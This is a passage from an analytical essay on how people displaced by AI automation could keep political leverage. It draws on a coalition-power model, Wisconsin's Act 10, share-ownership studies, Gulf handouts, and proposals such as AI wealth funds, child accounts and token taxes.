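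Suppose three groups have power 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could expel the third. If 3 and 4 expelled 5, however, 4 would have more than half of the remaining power and would expel 3. The weaker partner in any pair would also be expelled, so it refuses to help expel the third group, and all three stay.

If we add a group with power 10, it can't win alone, because it has less than half of the total of 22. Nobody will join it, because it would dominate any partners it kept. The other three groups have a combined power of 12, so they can remove it, and they know they will be safe from one another afterwards.

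Changing the numbers shows how much a weak group's position depends on the others.

| Power of each group | Who remains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | The weaker partner in any pair would go next |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | They have 12 of 22 and are safe from one another |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 | It has more than half by itself |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | They have 9 of 14, and none could then win alone |
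| 0.5, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | A group with 0.5 can't protect anyone |

When the fourth group has power 2, it survives and the group with 5 doesn't. The fourth group is a useful partner for the group with 3 because together they can stop the group with 4 from taking over, and it claims a smaller share of the benefits than the group with 5 would. A fourth group with power 0.5 would not help the group with 3, since their combined power of 3.5 is still less than 4.

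A group with no power is in the worst position. Other groups can expel it without making themselves easier to remove, so they have no reason to defend it out of fear of being next. A displaced majority with no votes and no means of disruption would be in roughly this position.

Fear of being next works better as a reason to act early. Suppose new machines would reduce the weakest group's power from 3 to 0.5, leaving the others at 4 and 5. The strongest group would then have more than half the total power and could expel the other two. So the group with 4 should oppose the machines, even though they don't affect its own power. By the same logic, dockworkers or doctors who expect automation later have a reason to defend workers who face it now.

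In the model, every group knows how powerful the others are and thinks several steps ahead. Real groups often misjudge each other's power and what will happen later. Rulers can also choose partners who are unlikely to unite against them. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on how dictators try to stay in power, including why they appoint political loyalists to jobs that require competence.

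### Wisconsin's police and firefighters

In 2011, Wisconsin's government took leverage from some workers and spared others. That February, its new Republican governor, Scott Walker, proposed a law known as Act 10. It limited most public employees' unions to bargaining over base wages and stopped employers from deducting union dues from pay. Each union also had to win a vote every year with the support of at least 51% of all the workers it represented, rather than 51% of those who voted. The law exempted police and firefighters.

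The state's official reason for exempting public safety workers was their leverage. *Wisconsin Education Association Council v. Walker* (Flaum, 2013), a federal appeals court ruling that upheld the law, accepted that the state couldn't risk a strike by these workers. Teachers did stage a mass sick-out that closed schools, but the state endured it.

The unions that sued called the exemption a political favour. All five public employee organisations that had endorsed Walker in 2010 represented exempt workers. The law exempted motor vehicle inspectors, whose association had endorsed him, but not prison guards. However, it also exempted members of the statewide firefighters' union and the largest police union, both of which had endorsed his opponent.

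Many of the exempt workers sided with the others. Mahlon Mitchell, the president of the firefighters' union, slept in the state Capitol with 60 other firefighters during the protests. He said that the governor was trying to divide the unions and that his members couldn't let that happen (Democracy Now!, *Despite Exemption from Anti-Union Bill, Wisconsin Firefighters Stand with Public Sector Workers*). The police didn't force protesters out when a deadline to leave the building passed (MPR News, *Police won't boot protesters from Wis. Capitol*, 2011).

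Some of them also worried about themselves. Jim Palmer, who led the largest police union, said that if police and firefighters were the only workers with bargaining rights and towns still lacked money, "we would be next". Michigan Public's *Originally exempt, Wisconsin police and firefighters now face cuts (Part 2)* (2012) shows that he was partly right. Within a year, hundreds of police and firefighters were paying more for pensions or health care. In Madison, the unions agreed to raise pension contributions by three percentage points in return for no layoffs. Elsewhere, local governments used a later state budget law to raise health costs without the unions' consent.

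The alliance failed to stop the law. Protesters collected about a million signatures to force a vote on removing Walker, but he won it. WPR's *Wisconsin's Act 10 is back in court* cites a report which found that no state had a larger decline in union membership between 2000 and 2020, though part of that period came before the law. The exempt workers had marched and campaigned but never withheld the work the state was afraid of losing. The head of Madison's firefighters' union called for a general strike, but it didn't happen.

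Fifteen years later the law is still in force. The exemption became its main legal weakness when a judge struck the law down in 2024 because of the way it divided similar employees into two classes. That ruling never took effect, and an appeals court reversed it in July 2026 (Bauer, 2026, *Wisconsin's appeals court overturns ruling that had restored collective bargaining power*). All five Democratic candidates for governor had promised to repeal the law. In November the state's highest court agreed to hear the unions' case (Johnson, 2026, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Will Hear Act 10 Lawsuit*), about a week after an election in which Democrats won power at all levels (Daily News, 2026, *Wisconsin Supreme Court will hear Act 10 challenge*). The affected workers' best chance of recovering their rights therefore comes from voters and judges, more than from the colleagues the law spared.

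### What owners want

Tens of millions of pension savers own small amounts of stock, and owning it might change whose side they take. *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) tested whether owning shares affects how people vote. Before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo recruited 1,345 Jewish voters and randomly assigned 1,036 of them to receive $50 or $100 in Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, which they could trade for up to seven weeks. The rest formed a control group.

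In the control group, 36% voted for parties that were sceptical of peace talks and 25% for parties that wanted to restart them. Among those offered assets, support was 4 to 5 percentage points lower for the sceptical parties and 4 to 6 points higher for those that wanted to restart talks. The effect on voting intentions was still present a year later.

Jha and Shayo think following the markets made people more aware of what conflict costs the whole economy. Personal profit doesn't seem to explain the effect, because it was at least as strong among people whose assets the researchers had cashed out before election day.

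But the new investors didn't become more supportive of redistribution. Their answers to four questions on economic policy barely changed overall, and they became slightly less likely to say the government is responsible for helping the poor, though that result comes from one question and could be chance. Still, the experiment suggests that share ownership might turn savers against wars or riots that damage the economy without making them want to share its profits. A stake of $100 is tiny compared with a lifetime's savings, though, and Jha and Shayo say larger stakes could affect votes through self-interest.

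Very rich people have much more at stake. Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area for a small 2013 study. Only 17% of them thought the government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the public, and 35% thought the federal government should spend whatever it takes to give all children good public schools, compared with 87% of the public.

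Technology founders may be different. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 technology founders and executives in 2017 and found that most supported higher taxes on the rich and universal health care. But they were hostile to business regulation and wanted trade unions to have less influence. People with these views might willingly pay for a basic income and still oppose anything that gave its recipients the power to insist on it.

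Private generosity has the same limitation. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep that promise, a lot of money could reach people who need it, but the founders will decide who receives it and for what.

### Fear of unrest in the Gulf

The Gulf oil states already support many citizens whose work their economies hardly need. In Qatar, foreigners make up more than 90% of the workforce. Rulers have been especially generous to citizens when they had reason to fear revolt.

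In January 2011, as protests spread from Tunisia, Kuwait announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) for every citizen and more than a year of free basic food. Officially, the gift celebrated national anniversaries. Over the next two months, Saudi Arabia's king promised about $130 billion in spending on housing, pay and benefits. The plan also included 60,000 new jobs in the ministry that runs the police, so it strengthened the state's ability to suppress unrest as well as rewarding people for staying quiet. A ruler with robotic police could suppress unrest more cheaply and might see less need for the rewards.

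Foreign workers received almost none of this, although the Gulf economies would stop without them. Employers can replace any one of them, and governments can deport those who organise. Even a group that an economy needs has little leverage if its members can't act together.

Kuwait's citizens have a financial reason to keep foreign residents excluded. The country has roughly 1.5 million citizens and 3.4 million foreign residents. If the state distributed $50 billion a year, each person would get about $33,000 if only citizens were paid, or about $10,000 if everyone were. In 2020, citizens had some political power through their elected parliament, and its members considered a law to cap the number of foreigners from each country.

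The citizens' own position then became less secure. In May 2024 Kuwait's ruler suspended parliament for up to four years. The government later revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage. The remaining citizens might reasonably have feared losing theirs too, but they no longer had a parliament through which to object.

### Whether sympathy would last

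Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, expects welfare and charity to keep growing with wealth. In 1880, the governments of countries that are now rich spent about 1% of national income or less on pensions, health care and help for the poor. By 2022, the average OECD government spent about 21%.

However, much of this spending is insurance that taxpayers expect to use themselves, and its recipients can vote. Where neither is true, people have given more money as they got richer, but not a larger share of their income. American charitable donations have stayed at around 2% of national income since the 1970s, and rich countries' foreign aid fell from about 0.5% of their national income in 1961 to 0.33% in 2024. If AI multiplied incomes many times over, even a constant share might keep everyone comfortable, provided that owners kept giving it and it reached everyone.

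Leicht doubts that these groups would side with everyone else once their lives had little in common. He imagines the payments becoming a divisive political issue, and suspects that people who see the majority as contributing nothing would have little sympathy for its protests. There is some support for this in the work of the economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser, who attribute about half of the difference in welfare spending between the United States and Europe to America's greater ethnic diversity, which they argue made it easier for opponents of welfare to present the poor as outsiders.

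Leicht cites the cuts to American foreign aid. In March 2025 the US government said it had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID. It closed the agency that July, although foreign aid had been only about 1% of federal spending.

Before the cuts, USAID had lasted more than 60 years even though its recipients couldn't vote in US elections. But donors also had selfish reasons to give. After the Soviet Union collapsed and stopped competing for allies, rich countries' aid fell from 0.33% of their national income in 1992 to 0.22% in 1997. Sympathy alone might have sustained only a much smaller programme.

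Family ties are less likely to fade, and most members of the larger holdout groups would have displaced relatives. These ties are more likely to help other people when members can't afford to support their relatives themselves. A nurse who earns $90,000 can't give ten relatives $20,000 a year each, so she has a reason to support public payments for everyone. A founder with billions can support every cousin and has no such reason.

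The table shows what seems to be the strongest motive on each side for each group.

| Holdout group | Main reason to help the majority | Main reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling owners of AI companies | Conviction | They would pay much of the cost |
| Pension savers | Displaced children and grandchildren | Automation raises the value of their savings |
| Owners of land, energy and chip plants | Unrest could damage sites they can't move | Their main customers are other companies |
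| Relational workers | They need customers with money | Displaced workers compete for their jobs |
| Licensed and unionised workers | Fear of being next | Cheaper machines would help the majority |
| Soldiers and police | Displaced relatives | Rulers can pay them to stay loyal |
| Staff of AI companies | Conviction | They own shares |

### Groups with opposed interests

Holdout groups would also have disputes with one another. Owners of AI companies want cheap chips and electricity, while owners of chip plants and power stations want high prices.

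AI companies are also in direct conflict with licensed workers, since an AI service that renews prescriptions makes money by doing what doctors do. Pension savers have a milder version of the same conflict. A fund that owns shares in a shipping company gains at dockworkers' expense if ports automate. Some people would be on both sides, such as a nurse whose pension fund invests in companies that make robotic carers.

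Police and unionised workers can become opponents when a government orders police to break up a strike, though Wisconsin shows they don't have to. Soldiers have an even stronger reason to fear AI companies, which could build their replacements. Employees at these companies who refuse to work on autonomous weapons therefore help preserve soldiers' leverage, whether or not they intend to, and the two groups might have more in common with each other than with their employers.

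Conflict between powerful groups can benefit people who have little power. In 1846, after a campaign by factory owners, Britain's Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, taxes on imported grain that had kept landowners' rents high. The next year Parliament limited the working day for women and young people in textile mills to ten hours. Many landowners voted for the limit, some apparently to get back at the factory owners. Most mill workers had no vote, but they gained from the quarrel, at a time when the mills still couldn't run without them.

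## Spreading ownership of AI more widely

If a displaced majority owned part of the machines, it would depend less on quarrels between powerful groups. Several governments, companies and researchers therefore want to give most people a stake in AI while their work still matters, so that they get some of the income that moves from wages to owners.

Income from AI shares alone wouldn't give people leverage. Their leverage also depends on who votes the shares, whether people can sell their stake, and how easily a government could cancel it.

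| What the citizen gets | Who votes the shares | Can the citizen sell it? | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend from a public fund | Officials | No | Legislators cut the payment |
| Shares of their own | The citizen, or a fund manager | Usually | The state seizes them, or the citizen sells |
| Account for a child | The fund manager | Only as an adult | Legislators change the rules |
| Computing power | The data centre's shareholders | If the rules allow it | The operator cuts off access |
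| Cash from a tax | Existing shareholders | No | Legislators repeal the tax or payment |

### Public funds

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. It would take half of every company with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots, by requiring the company to issue new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, so its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

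The fund would receive half of each class of shares, including those with extra votes. A founder with 61% of the votes would be left with about 30.5%. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose directors, who would have to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety even if doing so hurt the company. The president would pick the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, so citizens could influence the companies only through the politicians they elect.

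The bill allows yearly payouts of 5% of the fund's value, but Congress would have to approve the spending. Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimated the stake at $7 trillion, which implies the companies were worth about $14 trillion in June. The table applies the same valuation and payout rate to smaller stakes and divides the money among 275 million American adults.

| Public stake | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per adult |
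|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.7 trillion | $35 billion | $127 |
| 10% | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $255 |
| 50% | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,273 |

A fund that owned 10% of just OpenAI and Anthropic would pay much less. Private investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion in mid-2026, according to PYMNTS, and investors expected Anthropic to be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion when it listed. Those two stakes would together be worth $235 billion to $285 billion and pay each adult $43 to $52 a year.

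The fund might not have the cash to pay even these sums, because fast-growing companies often pay small dividends or none. If the companies in the table paid out 1% of their value, a fund that owned 10% of them would receive $14 billion, or $51 per adult, and would have to sell shares to pay the rest.

A fund with a 10% stake in AI companies could not replace wages today. Paying every adult $40,000 a year would cost $11 trillion, about 160 times the fund's payout. But if AI companies took over most of the economy, their shares might rise enormously, so the stake would gain value as people came to need it more.

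Roll Call (2026) thought the bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but the bill will lapse with the old Congress, so someone would have to reintroduce it. In a survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

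President Trump also likes the general idea, calling it "a beautiful thing" in a quote in Axios' *Trump* (2026), though people in the industry had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind. Sam Altman suggested 5%, but Google, Meta and Anthropic gave no sign that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump had ordered work on a national wealth fund in February 2025 without mentioning AI. An executive order can't create such a fund, as an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

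OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, The Decoder reports. The company calls its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Tech Policy Press criticises the plan as vague about how the fund would work. The British MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

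Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that owned part of them might hesitate to restrict them, and it would start to resemble an oil state. Stanford complains in an opinion article, *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, that all of these plans leave the shares with the government. That complaint seems right if the aim is to give people leverage over the government as well as the companies.

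### Accounts for children and shares of one's own

The United States already gives children investments through Trump Accounts, which a 2025 tax law created. The Treasury has opened one for every eligible child with a Social Security number. Nearly 70 million children had an account by October (Tronco, 2026, *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*). The accounts held over $9 billion by 1 December (White House, 2026, *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion*), or about $130 each.

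The government adds $1,000 to a Trump Account only for children born from 2025 to 2028, and a parent has to claim the account, according to Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026). The money must go into index funds that mainly hold American companies. Children generally can't withdraw any of it before the year they turn 18, according to InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups*. The companies that run the funds normally vote the shares.

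At a 5% return, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. A family that also adds $5,000 a year, the current limit, ends up with about $143,000. The accounts give nearly every child a stake, but they could widen the gap between rich and poor children.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting these accounts hold stakes in AI companies directly. It recommends this even if unemployment is only about 5%, but reserves wealth funds and equity sharing for unprecedented unemployment. Direct stakes would give children more of the gains if AI companies did well, but less protection if the companies failed. Fortune (2026) describes a similar worry about letting billionaires donate shares to the accounts, since one child might receive shares that soar like Nvidia's and another shares that collapse like Enron's.

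In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel suggest helping small investors get the returns that rich ones get. Governments could let banks invest savings deposits more freely, backed by stronger deposit insurance, or tax private companies more heavily so that more of them sell shares to the public. They also raise the possibility of limiting how fast people may spend their assets, because in an economy without wages, someone who spent everything might never recover, and their children might not either.

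If a tenth of the remaining owners sold their shares each year, only 12% would still own any after 20 years. Banning sales would prevent this, but owners could then no longer punish a badly run company by selling.

### Computing power

In 2024 Altman suggested that everyone might get a share of a future AI model's computing power, to use, resell or donate. In May 2026 the world had the computing power of around 20 million H100s. Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, that would give each person about 21 hours a year on one chip, worth about $64 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour.

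The share could become far more valuable if AI did most of the world's work, but the holder would own a claim on someone else's machines and have no vote on how the owner ran them.

### Taxes paid out in cash

A government could leave ownership as it is and tax the owners. It would have to tax something other than wages, because automation would shrink what wage taxes can raise. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula for the largest share of national income that a government can collect from labour:

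(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5% of national income when the capital share is 40% to 17% when it is 80% and 5% when it is 95%.

Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, which takes a larger percentage from richer owners. They accept that it would slow growth more than taxing capital does today, because growth would depend on how much people saved. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. Around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing it does less to discourage saving.

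The rate of a wealth tax would have to reflect how much capital earns. A yearly tax of 2% takes 40% of someone's investment income if the return is 5%, but only 10% if the return is 20%.

Owners could respond by investing abroad. Tax havens have small economies today because few people live in them, so other countries can punish them without losing much. Trammell and Patel warn that under full automation, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten any country that tried to punish it. They hope AI might make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but call this hope tenuous.

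Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that AI companies bill for. With a 10% tax, a company that charged $1 for tokens would pay the government 10 cents. The firms that supply the computing power would check the token counts, so that AI companies couldn't easily understate them. The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, so countries without a leading AI company would benefit too.

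The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a business that used AI to design cars would pay nothing. This avoids taxing the same product at several stages, but it leaves untaxed much of the value AI would create in an automated economy. If Americans spent $50 billion a year on AI services for themselves, a 10% tax would raise $5 billion, or $18 per adult. The paper also assumes people remain the main consumers.

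Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for taxes on AI companies or capital gains to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*, 2026). He has also appealed to other billionaires' self-interest, writing that if they don't support a good tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob" (Axios, *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, 2026). They would have less reason to fear this if automated police could control the mob.

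### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from public investments since 1982. Its voters approved the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue. The constitution bars the legislature from spending the money originally deposited, but lets it spend the investment earnings that pay for the dividend.

At first, Alaskans defended the earnings too. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of them to balance its budget, and 83% said no. But oil revenue fell sharply after 2014, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the dividend money, cutting each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that the dividend needs the legislature's approval each year like any other spending, even though a law set out how to calculate it.

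Mike Dunleavy was elected governor of Alaska in 2018 after promising much larger dividends. The legislature mostly refused to pay them, because the earnings that funded dividends now also supported schools and other services. According to Sanders's bill, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend ever paid was also $1,000, worth more than $3,000 in today's money.

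Alaska's widespread benefits created voters who defended them, and its fund has survived for 50 years. But those voters couldn't protect the size of the payment once the state wanted the money for something else. Sanders's fund would be more vulnerable than Alaska's because an ordinary law could abolish all of it.

Norway's government spends about 3% of the value of its sovereign wealth fund each year, roughly $9,000 per inhabitant, through the ordinary budget rather than paying citizens a dividend. The 3% limit is a political agreement that parliament could abandon, but parties have mostly kept to it since 2001. Norwegians benefit from the fund because their government is accountable to them.

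Norway's central bank votes the shares of the country's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies on average. A stake that small rarely gives the fund much power over a company. In November 2025, for example, it voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but Tesla's shareholders approved it with more than 75% of the vote.

The same month, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's rules on excluding companies for ethical reasons while it reviewed them. The government feared the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, on which its returns depended. A public fund that owned a large part of the AI industry would probably face similar pressure to put profit first.

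### Russian and Czech vouchers

After communism, Russia and Czechoslovakia tried to give ordinary people shares in state companies. Like the people who now want to spread ownership of AI, some reformers hoped to create a large class of owners who would defend the new system.

Russia began giving each citizen a voucher in October 1992, about 148 million in all. People could exchange them for shares, hand them to an investment fund or sell them. Inflation was destroying savings, and many people sold their vouchers for less than $20. Managers and workers could buy most of the shares in their own companies on special terms, and managers then bought out many of the workers.

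The biggest fortunes came mainly from a separate scheme in 1995. The government borrowed from banks against its shares in some of the country's most valuable companies and never repaid the loans. Khodorkovsky's bank gained control of Yukos this way for about $300 million, a small fraction of what the company was soon worth.

In Czechoslovakia, adults could pay 1,000 crowns, about a week's wages, for a book of points to bid for shares. They were not allowed to sell the points but could entrust them to investment funds, which received more than 70% of the points in the first round. One businessman, Viktor Kožený, promised people ten times their money within about a year. Insiders later stripped his funds and some others of much of their value, a practice Czechs called tunnelling.

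The Russian case shows why people short of cash may not stay owners for long. The Czech case shows that a ban on selling isn't enough, because people can keep an investment and still lose control of it. Someone with a few shares has little reason to spend weeks checking what a fund manager is doing. Child accounts have the same weakness, though modern index funds are much better regulated than the Czech funds were.

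### Whether owners could keep their stake

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht asks why someone couldn't "just disown" people whose only leverage was the computing power they held. The question applies to every ownership stake that depends on courts and police to enforce it.

Other owners would gain if a government cancelled a public stake in AI companies. Cancelling a 10% stake would increase their share of the companies by 11%, and cancelling a 50% stake would double it.

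The usual reply is that millions of people would vote against any government that tried to take their stakes. Alaska's experience with its oil dividend partly supports this, but it also suggests that the payment has to be large enough to matter. Few people would change their vote over $255 a year, but many might over several thousand. People would therefore defend a larger stake more strongly, but more people would also profit from taking it.

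None of these precedents tests Leicht's question directly. Alaskans could vote, work and sue throughout their disputes over the dividend. Most Russians and Czechs who lost their shares sold them or trusted the wrong manager, and no government had to take the shares by force. Broad ownership gives voters a strong reason to defend their property, but their power to do so still comes from the vote or from their ability to cause disruption.

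Even a powerful state can lose access to what it owns abroad. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves. Norway invests its whole sovereign wealth fund abroad, much of it in the United States, so it too depends on foreign governments to respect its property. A country without AI companies of its own would face the same risk if it bought shares in American ones.

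A fund with half the votes in every large AI company would have a claim to income, and its directors might also be able to stop a company from selling robots to a government that planned to use them against its own people. But Sanders's bill would give those votes to seven commissioners. A president who, with help from Congress, filled the commission with loyalists would control those votes as well as the army.
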